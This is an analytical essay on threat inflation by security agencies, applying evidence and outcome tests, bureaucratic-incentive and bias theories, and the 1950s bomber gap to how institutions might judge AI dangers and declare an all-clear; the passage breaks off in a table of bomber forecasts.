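# Threat inflation by security institutions and what it implies for AI emergencies

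## What threat inflation means and why it matters for AI

Threat inflation is speech or official assessment that conveys more danger than the available evidence supports, whether or not the speaker is lying. The term is used in the study of US foreign policy. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) recounts how it reached a wider public through the war on terror and the campaign for the invasion of Iraq. Critics make the same charge about older alarms, such as American fears in the 1950s that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Most of these disputes concern both a threat assessment, which is an official judgment of how likely and how harmful a danger is, and what politicians then said about it.

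AI is now a regular subject of such judgments. It was a major subtheme of the US intelligence agencies' annual threat report in March 2026, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, warned of grave danger and called for slower development, as ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported. That same month the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, released *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of national security professionals, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. A majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

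Warnings about AI have also drawn accusations of exaggeration. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) argued that technologists profit from the attention that talk of doom brings them. Klippenstein wrote that spy agencies are "far from immune to threat inflation", but thinks their view of AI as a technology that magnifies existing threats is about right.

### Lying, error and caution

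In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Benjamin Friedman defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and adds that it "need not involve lying". He gives the example of someone who warns a skier on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of heliskiers (people who ride helicopters to remote slopes) killed by avalanches in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but they mislead the skier because the speaker leaves out that an avalanche on a gentle New Hampshire slope is very unlikely. Friedman thinks US leaders commonly do the same thing, describing a dangerous possibility and leaving the audience to guess how probable it is.

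Lying is therefore one of several ways to inflate a threat. An analyst who sincerely reads too much into the evidence, whether from fear, habit or a superior's expectations, also inflates the threat. But an analyst who faithfully reports misleading evidence can be wrong about a threat without inflating it.

Friedman would put more weight on motive, arguing that leaders mislead the public on purpose and that this is the main cause of national errors about threats. In Friedman's view, scholars blame misperception too readily, partly because this diagnosis flatters them by implying that leaders need their help, and partly because the cures it suggests, such as better intelligence and analysis, threaten no important organisation. Friedman may well be right about politics, but motive is a poor basis for a definition because it is mostly hidden and the public is equally misled either way. Motive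 does matter when choosing a remedy, since better training can help an analyst who misjudges a threat but won't stop an official from deliberately exaggerating one.

Caution is harder to separate from inflation, as Friedman concedes, especially when the speaker's job is to warn. Someone can urge precautions against a small chance of something terrible without inflating the threat, as long as they state the chance accurately. A household that insures against a one-in-a-thousand fire is behaving sensibly, but an insurance agent who says the home will probably burn down is inflating the risk, even if the policy is worth buying.

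By that measure, an alarming number is not necessarily inflated. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord builds the figure from a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity and, if they do, a 20 percent chance that humanity fails to keep control of its future. Because Ord states both estimates, a critic who thinks either is far too high knows what to dispute. In *The Precipice* (2020), the book behind the interview, Ord writes of being glad to be "pinned down" in this way, so that others can look for improvements.

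### Two tests

Calling a warning exaggerated assumes that some level of alarm would have been accurate. Some security scholars decline to make this assumption. Securitisation theory treats security as a status that political actors create when they persuade others that something is an existential threat requiring extraordinary measures. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies the theory to AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China. The theory is useful for studying how AI became a security issue, but it offers no way to judge whether a given warning was exaggerated, because it does not treat security as an objective condition that the warning could be checked against.

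Thrall and Cramer do suppose a right size. They describe threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify", and they admit that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find the definition imperfect. The word "attempt" brings intention back in. The disinterested analyst is the more useful part, and Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, spells out what such an analyst would look for. Kaufmann, a scholar of international relations, sets threat inflation against "ordinary conservatism" and gives four signs, any one of which is enough:

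1. The claims go beyond the range of ambiguity that disinterested experts would find plausible.
2. The speaker consistently asserts the worst case on a range of factual questions that have little to do with one another. Honest analysis would be unlikely to come out that way every time.
3. The speaker applies a double standard to intelligence, accepting alarming reports more easily than reassuring ones.
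4. The argument is circular. A government's hostile intentions prove that it has weapons, and the weapons prove the intentions.

An investigator can look for the last three in documents and speeches without knowing how large the danger really was. The first is harder to establish because it depends on finding experts with nothing at stake and on how much those experts disagree. On AI they disagree a great deal. Ord remarks that an estimate of 2 percent would not be very far from his own 10 percent, because the field is so uncertain that a little evidence can move an estimate by a factor of five. With a plausible range that wide, few estimates fall outside it, although claims of certainty in either direction still do.

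Thrall and Cramer summarise a deeper objection from realists in international relations, who stress that states can never be sure of one another's intentions. Realists accept that hindsight can sometimes show that an estimate was too high, but they think it is mostly impossible to know which estimates were implausible at the time. They have a point about hard cases, but it does not cover a speaker who drops the qualifications from an assessment before reading it out. Their objection is also a good reason to separate two questions. The first, the evidence test, is whether the statement conveyed more danger than the evidence available at the time supported. If it did, the warning fails the test and is threat inflation. The second, the outcome test, is whether the danger turned out to be as large as the statement claimed. A warning of a danger that proves absent or much smaller than stated is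 a false alarm, and a failure to warn of a danger that proves real is a miss.

Suppose a navy photographs forty new submarine pens in a neighbouring country, and two defectors who have never met each report that the pens are full. The navy's analysts write that the neighbour probably has about forty submarines. Years later it emerges that most of the pens were empty and that the neighbour had planted both defectors. The analysts' estimate fails the outcome test, but it passes the evidence test because it was reasonable given what they had. Suppose instead that the navy has one blurred photograph of a single pen, and the minister announces that the neighbour certainly has forty submarines. If forty submarines later put to sea, the claim passes the outcome test by luck, but the minister still inflated the threat because the photograph didn't justify the claim.

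Disputes about intelligence often arise because critics judge it by different tests. Before the 2003 invasion, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Brookings' *Can the C.I.A. Really Be That Bad?* calls the overall assessments "entirely reasonable" for their time and, in hindsight, largely wrong. The political scientist Robert Jervis similarly found the agencies' reading of Saddam Hussein more plausible than the alternatives. According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of Jervis's book, the real failure was the certainty with which the agencies presented that reading. A critic in The New York Review of Books disagreed, arguing that we can learn what we need to know from the nature and sheer size of the error.

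That last argument infers the answer to the evidence test from the result of the outcome test. The planted defectors show that this inference can fail, but it has some value because a long run of errors in the same direction is close to Kaufmann's second sign. Kaufmann blames top officials who chose assessments for their political usefulness. An agency's document and a minister's speech about it can be judged differently.

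The outcome test works best on plain matters of fact, such as how many bombers a country had, and is much weaker on probabilities. Someone who gives a danger a one-in-ten chance expects that it probably won't happen, so its absence doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Harm may also be avoided because the warning prompted precautions, or through luck. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about the book, Ord describes a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962, overheating and under practice depth charges from American ships whose crews did not know that it carried a nuclear weapon. The captain ordered the crew to fire it, and the political officer agreed. The commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Nobody died, so judging the danger by casualties would miss how close the crew came to firing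 a nuclear weapon.

The outcome test has a further defect for the worst dangers people attribute to AI, because after an extinction nobody would be left to record that the threat had been underestimated. Assessments of these dangers therefore have to be judged mostly by the evidence test. That test has to apply to understatement as well as overstatement, because penalizing only overstatement would reward officials for keeping quiet.

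### Existential security and the long reflection

Some philosophers have a plan for humanity that depends heavily on judging correctly when a danger is over. It starts from the idea of an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition covers extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia that humanity can't escape.

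Ord proposes three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, when the risk of existential catastrophe "is low and stays low". Then, in the long reflection, it works out what would be of most value before taking irreversible steps. Finally, it acts on the answer. Ord compares this to people in a burning house who put out the fire and install alarms and sprinklers, then think about how best to use what they have, and then use it. In his view, people may start on the later questions now, but securing the future is the task of this age and much of the rest can wait for later generations.

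The words "stays low" matter because even a small risk accumulates if it persists. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes Ord's arithmetic. If the risk were a steady 1 percent per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average and have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. If the risk instead started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, the risks would never total more than 10 percent, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would stay above 90 percent. MichaelA adds that a constant risk would also suffice if it were small enough: one in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1 percent over a trillion years. In either case, a finding that humanity has reached existential security is partly a forecast about a very long future, so a quiet decade would not establish it.

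William MacAskill, another philosopher, set out the same order two years before Ord's book, in the Future of Life Institute's 2018 podcast *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. Asked where societies should be heading, MacAskill said the key thing is to "punt" the question until people can think about it properly. They would first reduce the risk of extinction "basically to zero", then build a society that keeps its options open and reflects, perhaps for a million years. MacAskill argued that most people in most periods have held moral views that now look abominable, that present views probably contain similar mistakes, and that a million years is a short delay compared with the time available. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, reports that other proponents suggest different lengths, from centuries upwards.

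MacAskill and Ord set slightly different thresholds for existential risk. MacAskill wanted it reduced "basically to zero", whereas Ord calls zero an impossible target and warns that trying to reach it may backfire. MacAskill thought events were very unlikely to follow the plan, and Ord calls getting anywhere close to it a real challenge. According to the EA Forum entry, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson object to reducing risk before the long reflection, because removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform, on matters such as global government. MacAskill has since widened the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which treats the long reflection as one proposal among possible others for a "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a very good future without having settled what that future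 is. His provisional list of what such a society might need still includes very low catastrophic risk.

Anyone who follows the original order needs an all-clear, an official finding that a danger has fallen to an acceptable level, before the long reflection can start. For AI, this finding would naturally come from an AI security body, meaning a public institution responsible for assessing or reducing serious dangers from AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But such a body may lose money, powers or its whole purpose if it reports that the danger has passed. If it never reports this, then even if nobody lies, the questions of value that Ord and MacAskill would leave until later could be postponed indefinitely.

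## How agencies and officials can gain from overstated dangers

The standard argument that officials want bigger agencies comes from the economist William Niskanen. His *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) treated a government agency as a monopoly that sells its services to a single buyer, the legislature. *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, by the economist David Friedman, restates the officials' motive, which is that controlling more money makes them more important. The legislature knows what each level of service is worth to it, but only the agency knows what the service costs. The agency therefore picks the largest output that the legislature will pay for and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

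Suppose a legislature values a fleet of q patrol ships at 20q − q² million dollars a year, so that each ship adds less than the one before, and each ship costs 12 million a year to run. The public gains most from four ships, which are worth 64 million and cost 48 million. The head of the coastguard asks for eight, which are worth 96 million and cost 96 million. If the legislature believes that a smaller fleet would be poor value, it approves all eight, and the public loses the 16 million it would have gained from four ships, because the other four cost 16 million more than they add in value.

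Niskanen's officials mislead the legislature about costs, but they could also mislead it about danger. The value of a patrol ship depends on how many smugglers or enemy submarines there are, and the legislature learns that largely from the coastguard too. If alarming reports raise the legislature's valuation to 22q − q², the fleet can grow to ten ships and the budget to 120 million. Ten ships are worth only 100 million, so the public would now be better off with no fleet.

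### Do officials want bigger budgets?

The evidence is thin, and some of it goes against Niskanen. In *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat*, Dolan (2002) compared the spending preferences of the public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career civil servants in the US federal government. The comparison used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 and covered 15 programmes. Executives wanted more spending than the public did on only two, the environment and foreign aid, according to Government Executive (2002). On Social Security, the federal pension scheme, 47 percent of the public wanted an increase, against fewer than 10 percent of executives. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled.

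Dolan concedes that executives may know more than the public about what the government already spends. What people tell a survey also differs from what they do at work. An executive can sincerely think that health spending is high enough and still push for the department's full budget request. The Senior Executive Service is a civilian body, so the sample did not include the generals and admirals who speak for the armed forces.

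Studies of actual spending don't settle the matter either. Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (1991) reports a 1977 analysis in which Borcherding regressed the growth of government on measures of income, wealth and population. Borcherding found that rising public demand explained only about half of the growth. Ambitious officials may account for some of the rest, but so may many other things. Agencies also go on spending sprees at the end of the financial year. The Mercatus Center's *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (2018) attributes these to a fear that leftover money will invite cuts, but notes that there has been little empirical research on them. This looks more like officials defending a budget than trying to enlarge it. None of these studies measured whether anyone exaggerated a danger to get money.

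Niskanen later retreated somewhat from his 1971 theory. According to adambrown.info's study notes, *Bureaucrats and politicians*, he corrected his claim about total budgets in a 1975 article and turned to the discretionary budget, roughly the money left after an agency has paid for the work expected of it. Niskanen (1996) called the 1971 theory clearly incomplete.

Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, proposed a different account of what officials want. In his bureau-shaping model, a bigger budget benefits everyone in an agency a little, so each official has reason to leave the fight for it to others. But senior officials can get better work for themselves. They would rather be in a small elite unit close to political power than manage a large organisation with many staff and many things that can go wrong, and they willingly hand routine work to contractors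 or other agencies.

Dunleavy's model weakens the case that agencies inflate threats to get bigger budgets, but it suggests another motive. A small unit that advises a prime minister on some danger has interesting work and access as long as the prime minister is worried about it. Its staff could lose both if the worry faded, even if their budget stayed the same.

### Who pays and who benefits

*The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why the people who pay for any exaggeration by agencies often don't object. The book is about public goods, which people can use without helping to pay for them and without leaving less for others. Everyone therefore has a reason to let someone else provide them. Small groups overcome this problem more easily because they can make their members take part and reward them for it.

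Benjamin Friedman's chapter for the Cato Institute applies Olson's argument to defence. Suppose a new radar network costs each of 130 million households ten dollars a year. A household would have to read about missile defence for many evenings to find out whether the country needs the radar, and could save at most ten dollars a year, so hardly anyone will bother. The company that builds the radar receives 1.3 billion dollars a year, so it has ample reason to hire experts and persuade the public that the missile threat is serious.

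In Friedman's theory, therefore, policy depends more on who gains and loses from the response to a threat than on how large the threat is. If the response concentrates benefits on a few people and spreads the costs thinly, he expects expensive and aggressive policy. If a few people would bear the costs and everyone would benefit slightly, a real threat may get little response, so the theory predicts missed threats as well as false alarms. He expects a balanced debate when both costs and benefits fall on organised groups, and indifference when neither does.

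Friedman thinks the United States is especially prone to threat inflation because it is so safe. A mistaken foreign policy could once lead to a European state's conquest, whereas most Americans now experience even a failed war as slightly higher taxes or debt. People pay attention when the burden falls on them in particular, and Friedman gives the example of the Vietnam War, when those likely to be drafted became better informed about the war and more likely to oppose it.

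Several groups outside the agencies also gain from alarm. Members of Congress often join the defence committees because they have a base or a weapons factory at home, and when they challenge an official threat assessment, they usually argue that it understates the danger. Weapons manufacturers are too obviously self-interested to be convincing, so they mostly leave the warnings to others and fund some of the experts who give them. Analysts at think tanks hope for jobs in a future administration and learn that discussing how to fight a threat is safer than asking whether it matters. Friedman calls the result selective speech. Les Aspin, a congressman who later became defence secretary, wrote that separate decisions like these have "the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one".

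Presidents can also gain from overstating dangers, because power in Washington is so dispersed that they often need a sense of crisis to get anything through Congress. In 1947 Harry Truman wanted money for Greece and Turkey from a public tired of foreign commitments. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) recounts that a senior senator purportedly told him to "scare the hell out of the American people". Truman got the money, but he then found it hard to reduce the alarm. His opponents asked why a president so worried about communism was doing so little against it in China. In 1948 he approved aid to the Chinese nationalists, though he had likened it to pouring money down a rat hole. Presidents may also hope an external threat will make them more popular, but Rosenberg cites research in which the boost to approval sometimes lasted only a week or two.

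Friedman illustrates the theory with many examples but doesn't test it systematically. The theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain agreement among agencies about a threat by their shared interest in alarm, and disagreement by their competition for money. It is more useful where it predicts which agency will exaggerate which threat.

### Attachment to a mission

That prediction comes from how organisations develop. In Friedman's account, an agency starts with a job and settles on a way of doing it, which the military calls doctrine. Doctrine requires specialists, and those who do the most important work come to lead the agency. They promote people like themselves and teach recruits that the work is vital. Changing the mission would then mean putting different specialists in charge, and few leaders will push themselves and their protégés aside.

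An agency run according to a doctrine has reason to stress the threats it is built to meet. Friedman expects agencies to promote a threat more when it fits their doctrine better, especially large organisations with a single clear purpose, such as the US Air Force. The Coast Guard has several missions and might hesitate to promote the threat of terrorism if counterterrorism would take its crews away from patrolling harbours. Some agencies refuse to take on new threats. Friedman says the Drug Enforcement Administration exists because the FBI was reluctant to pursue drug criminals.

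Officials can overstate a danger without being greedy or insincere. Someone who has spent thirty years hunting submarines will tend to think that submarines matter, and probably chose the career partly for that reason. When a threat fades, the specialists are still there, so their alarm can outlast it. Friedman suggests that their warnings may even grow louder because their jobs are now at risk. Rosenberg similarly argues that bodies set up to deal with one danger, such as the US National Counterterrorism Center, have a particular incentive to keep that danger looking serious enough to justify their existence.

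### Secrecy

Outsiders can't visit a foreign missile base to correct an exaggerated claim about it, as they could with a school or a hospital. The evidence comes from satellites, intercepted messages and informants. Governments control most of these sources and keep much of the evidence secret. Reporters depend on officials for access to it, so they have reason not to offend them. Friedman adds that the prestige of military service makes people reluctant to contradict a general about an enemy, especially if no other general has done so first.

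A separate intelligence agency should help, since its job is to be accurate and it doesn't operate the bombers, so Friedman expects the CIA to be more accurate than the armed forces' own intelligence units. But he also expects CIA analysts to lean towards the view of the military service most concerned, because that service may persuade them, because disagreeing alone is uncomfortable, and because the president they work for has also heard its view.

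Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from past estimates. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) complain in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that most intelligence estimates use words such as "might" and "possibly", which some readers take to mean a 20 percent chance and others 80 percent. Nobody can score such a forecast, even years later when the files are open. Officials can use classification and vague language to hide understated dangers as easily as overstated ones, so secrecy is better seen as a condition that lets both kinds of error persist than as a motive to exaggerate.

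### Blame

A more direct motive is fear of blame. Officials may face a public inquiry if they fail to warn of an attack, but only minor complaints if they warn of one that never comes. Simple algebra shows how strongly this difference can affect their decisions to issue warnings.

Let p be the probability that a danger is real. An official can warn or stay quiet. The official loses M, in reputation or career, by staying quiet about a real danger, and loses F by warning about one that isn't real. For simplicity, assume the official loses nothing when either choice proves right.

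- The expected cost of warning is (1 − p)F, because the warning is false with probability 1 − p.
- The expected cost of staying quiet is pM.

Warning is the better choice for the official when (1 − p)F is less than pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so warning pays whenever

p > F/(F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent and the official warns only of dangers that are more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, so that M = 99F, the threshold is F/(100F), or 1 percent. Suppose an official with that threshold thinks an attack has a 5 percent chance. Warning has an expected loss of 0.95F and silence an expected loss of 4.95F, so the official warns, and in 19 such cases out of 20 nothing happens. The official may have judged every probability correctly, even though an outsider who counted the false alarms might conclude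 that the official was incompetent or lying.

Critics of intelligence agencies confuse an analyst's skill at telling real dangers from imaginary ones with how much evidence the analyst requires before sounding the alarm. Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise, to separate the two. Two equally skilled analysts can have very different records if one worries more about missing a danger and the other about raising a false alarm. Pressing analysts to avoid one kind of mistake makes them commit more of the other, unless they also get better at reading the evidence.

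No one knows how large M is compared with F in real life. Rosenberg argues that politicians usually suffer more for seeming to underestimate a threat than for overestimating it, and that officials suffer more for devoting too few resources to a threat than too many. Rosenberg supports this with historical examples but also gives a counterexample. In 2012 Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney, his rival for president, for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States. Romney suffered politically for overstating a danger, though largely because he seemed to be neglecting terrorism.

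The ratio also changes with recent events. Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle in which an agency criticised for a miss lowers its threshold for warning, becomes known for false alarms, then raises the threshold again and makes another miss more likely. If a run of false alarms reduced M from 99F to 4F, the threshold would rise from 1 percent to 20 percent. An agency trying to avoid blame would therefore warn too much after a disaster and too little after a run of false alarms, whereas one seeking a larger budget would exaggerate all the time.

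Officials' third option is to say something nobody can prove wrong. Tetlock and Mellers think an agency blamed unfairly for unpredictable events will sensibly fill its estimates with qualifications. Some evidence fits this. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts working on the Middle East and found the analysts underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. Fear of blame is one possible reason, though the figures alone can't establish it.

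Holding people responsible for results does not always make their judgment worse. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament and found long-term benefits from accountability for outcomes. But a tournament scores forecasters on many questions, while an official inquiry usually follows a single catastrophe.

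### Acting on a small chance

A low threshold for warning can serve the public, just as it can be sensible to insure a house against an unlikely fire. Suppose a precaution costs C and would reliably prevent a loss of L that otherwise has probability p. The precaution is worth taking when p > C/L. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage and the precaution costs $500 million, the threshold is 0.5 percent. An official who puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent should therefore recommend the precaution, but would inflate the threat by announcing that an attack is likely.

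A larger possible loss can justify acting at a lower probability, but it doesn't make the loss more likely, so it can't support an inflated claim, though people often use it that way. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the distinction with the journalist Ron Suskind's portrayal of Dick Cheney, vice president in the Bush administration, as unwilling to tolerate even a 1 percent chance of missing an Iraqi weapons programme. They reply that leaders who think this may take their case to the public, but shouldn't press analysts for higher estimates. In their view, analysts should supply the probabilities and elected politicians should decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

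Politicians may not want to decide how much risk to accept. Few want to be on record as accepting any risk of missing a radiological bomb in an American city, but Tetlock and Mellers point out that refusing to tolerate any misses, taken literally, means accepting any number of false alarms. It is easier for everyone if the analysts' estimate is high enough to make the decision obvious.

Fear of blame also pushes officials to overstate dangers. If a 1 percent chance of an attack is enough to justify action, an official who puts the chance at 2 percent should only need to report that figure. But ministers may ignore so low a number, and after an attack the inquiry will find a document in which the official called it very unlikely. An official who wants protection therefore has reason to write that an attack is "a serious possibility" and let readers assume a higher probability. Analysts can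 also have public-spirited reasons for choosing stronger language, such as drawing attention to a danger they fear policymakers would otherwise miss. Tetlock and Mellers still count this as slipping a value judgment into a statement of fact. They would discourage it by scoring numerical forecasts on accuracy and penalising overestimates as heavily as underestimates.

For the worst dangers, an official's threshold may be too high. The most that officials can lose is their careers and reputations, however many people die, so M has a ceiling even though L can keep growing. If a danger is so terrible that society should take precautions at a chance of one in ten thousand, an official whose threshold is 1 percent will keep quiet until the chance is a hundred times that. If the danger is human extinction, there will be no inquiry afterwards, so the prospect of blame gives the official no reason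 to warn.

### Errors without a motive

All these explanations suppose that somebody gains from alarm. Thrall and Cramer's volume on the politics of fear also covers psychology, and its best-known contribution of that kind is *Hawkish Biases*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon (2009). They went through a list of predictable errors that experiments had uncovered and noticed that nearly all of them favoured hawks. *Hawkish Biases* discusses seven of these errors and claims that leaders who are subject to them will find hawkish advisers more persuasive than they should.

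One of the seven is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment by Jones and Harris, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They tended to assume that the writers believed what they wrote, even when told that the writers had not chosen their side. Kahneman and Renshon expect leaders to judge rival states in the same way, except that when a distrusted rival does something friendly, leaders conclude that it had no choice.

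Another is pseudo-certainty, which bears more directly on threat assessment. Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. Before it began, players had to choose between a sure 30 dollars and an 80 percent chance of 45 dollars, which they would receive only if they got through the first stage. Seventy-four percent chose the sure 30 dollars. But with the first stage included, the choice was between a 25 percent chance of 30 dollars and a 20 percent chance of 45, and when the experimenters described it that way, 58 percent preferred the 45. People had ignored the first stage of the game. Kahneman and Renshon think Israeli hawks did the same in the 1970s when they argued against returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. The Sinai would certainly be valuable if war came, but the hawks neglected the chance that there would be no war, and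 how returning the Sinai might affect that chance. The skier made the same mistake with the avalanche stories, and people can evidently make it without anyone misleading them.

The list explains hawkish behaviour better than it explains threat inflation, because some of the biases make people underrate a danger. Two examples are overconfidence about winning a war and the belief that one's own good intentions are obvious. Kahneman and Renshon illustrate the second with the American advance towards the Chinese border in the Korean War. US officials underrated the danger and discounted Chinese warnings, and China intervened with almost 800,000 troops. Kahneman and Renshon are modest about their idea. They rely on experiments that didn't involve conflict, found "no deep reason" for the pattern, and allow for exceptions.

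*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) provides better evidence about officials themselves. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries who were attending four staff colleges. Each official estimated the chances that thirty to forty statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials thought 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they thought 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. The officials were overconfident in both directions, but they erred more by believing false statements than by rejecting true ones. About 68 percent of them would have scored better by answering "50 percent" to every question.

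No one's budget depended on these survey answers, and no one was going to hold an inquiry into them. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys were about equally overconfident. So officials can overstate things without any incentive to do so, and Jeffrey Friedman suggests that this habit may partly explain threat inflation. But the bias he found is towards believing whatever statement people are asked to judge, and most of his statements were not about threats. It would inflate threats mainly because people ask security officials about threats. The same bias could make an official too ready to agree that a rival is building a weapon or, if asked that instead, that the rival has stopped.

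The officials were also giving quick, intuitive answers, and careful analysis may be more accurate. The Canadian forecasts were underconfident, and Nicholas Miller found that 199 US judgments about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. Jeffrey Friedman's officials did better after brief training. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups, and their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read it.

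### Rival agencies

Self-interest can also work against exaggeration. If the army overstates an enemy's strength to recruit more soldiers, the money may come from the air force, whose officers then have a reason to expose the claim and the expertise to do it. Their objections reach Congress and the press, revealing information that would otherwise have stayed secret. Benjamin Friedman acknowledges that this happens, and expects more of it when budgets are falling and between organisations that draw on the same funds. A president who wants to cut military spending or end a war also has a motive to play down threats.

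He doubts that such rivalry is usually enough. American defence budgets rise more often than they fall, and the army, navy and air force have each received roughly the same share since the Kennedy administration, so they have benefited from arguing for a larger total and leaving one another's claims alone. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 encouraged them to cooperate and discouraged open argument. Rivals may also respond to one exaggerated threat by promoting another that suits them better.

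Rivalry between services helps historians distinguish between possible reasons for an overestimate. If analysts in every service overrate an enemy by about the same amount, a shared bias or misleading evidence could be the cause. But when they all have the same photographs and the air force sees bombers where the army does not, a bias that everyone shares can't explain the difference, and it makes sense to ask what each service stood to gain.

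## The bomber gap, 1955–1957

In 1955 US intelligence agencies began to believe that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers faster than the United States. Neither country yet had a missile that could reach the other, so a nuclear attack would have come mostly from aircraft. The supposed Soviet lead, known as the bomber gap, never existed. The agencies' secret estimates have since been declassified, and historians know roughly how many bombers the Soviet Union had, so we can apply both the evidence test and the outcome test.

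Two Soviet aircraft, known in the West as the Bison and the Bear, caused the alarm. The Bison was a four-engine jet that Americans compared with their own new B-52, and the Bear was a slower four-engine turboprop.

### From ten aircraft to forty

American analysts had very little information about Soviet bombers. The Soviet government hid its air bases and aircraft factories, and according to the CIA history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, Western intelligence prized Moscow's military parades as a chance to see new weapons. A single Bison bomber flew over the May Day parade in 1954. In April 1955, observers saw as many as ten in formation at rehearsals for the next parade.

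Until then the agencies had expected about 50 of these bombers to be in service by mid-1957. *NSC Briefing* (1955), a paper for the president's National Security Council, sets out the Air Force's new calculation:

1. If ten were flying at once, at least 17 must exist.
2. If 17 existed, production must have started in August 1954, about a year earlier than the agencies had thought.
3. Production would therefore reach 55 aircraft by the end of 1955 and a peak rate of 13 a month by the end of 1957.
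4. By then the Soviet Union would have built 247.

The Aviation Day display at Tushino airfield in Moscow that July usually gets the blame for the bomber gap. The same ten Bisons appear to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers took them for at least 20. Analysts then made the usual allowance for planes under repair and concluded that the Soviet Union might have as many as 40. According to the CIA history, the ten were probably every Bison in existence. Accounts of the trick vary. In one, ten aircraft flew past and then returned with eight more. In another, from the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), ten Bears and Bisons flew past six times.

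The allowance for aircraft under repair inflated the estimate as much as the trick of flying the same planes past twice, since each doubled the count. Estimating 17 aircraft from ten seen assumes that about 60 percent could fly, and estimating 40 from 20 assumes that half could. Those are reasonable guesses for an ordinary day, but the Soviet air force had apparently made a special effort to get everything it owned into the air for the parade.

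### From forty aircraft to eight hundred

The forecasts were much further off. In March 1956 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgment in which any agency can record dissent. They estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears on 1 January, and expected it to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959.

The analysts based their forecast of 700 heavy bombers on the existing Soviet force, because no one had seen a Soviet plan for that number and they admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force with confidence. Soviet long-range aviation had 1,145 bombers, of which 760 were ageing propeller-driven copies of an American wartime plane. Since nothing suggested that the Soviet Union would disband any units, the analysts assumed that it would keep them all and replace the old aircraft with new ones.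 The forecast also rested on a judgment about what the Soviet Union ought to want, since the analysts assumed that its leaders would feel obliged to build up their means of attacking American nuclear forces and would rely mainly on aircraft until missiles were ready.

In the foreword, the analysts listed several things that could prove them wrong, including a Soviet decision to concentrate on missiles, which is roughly what happened. They added that they could not "say with confidence" that the Soviet Union would have these forces in 1959. But in the conclusions they left out the caveat and wrote that the Soviet Union "will have some 400 BISON and 300 BEAR aircraft". Someone who read only the conclusions would have thought the analysts were much more confident than they were.

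A second estimate later in 1956 raised the total again. The forecasts below come from the CIA history, the April 1955 briefing and two internal papers. One is the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). The other, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, was written by the president's son and aide and compares the 1957 and 1958 estimates. The figures in those two estimates include tankers, which refuel bombers in flight.

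| Forecast | Soviet heavy bombers expected |
|---|---|
| NIE, 1954 | about 100 jets by mid-1959 |
| Air Force, April 1955 | 247 Bisons by the end of 1957 |
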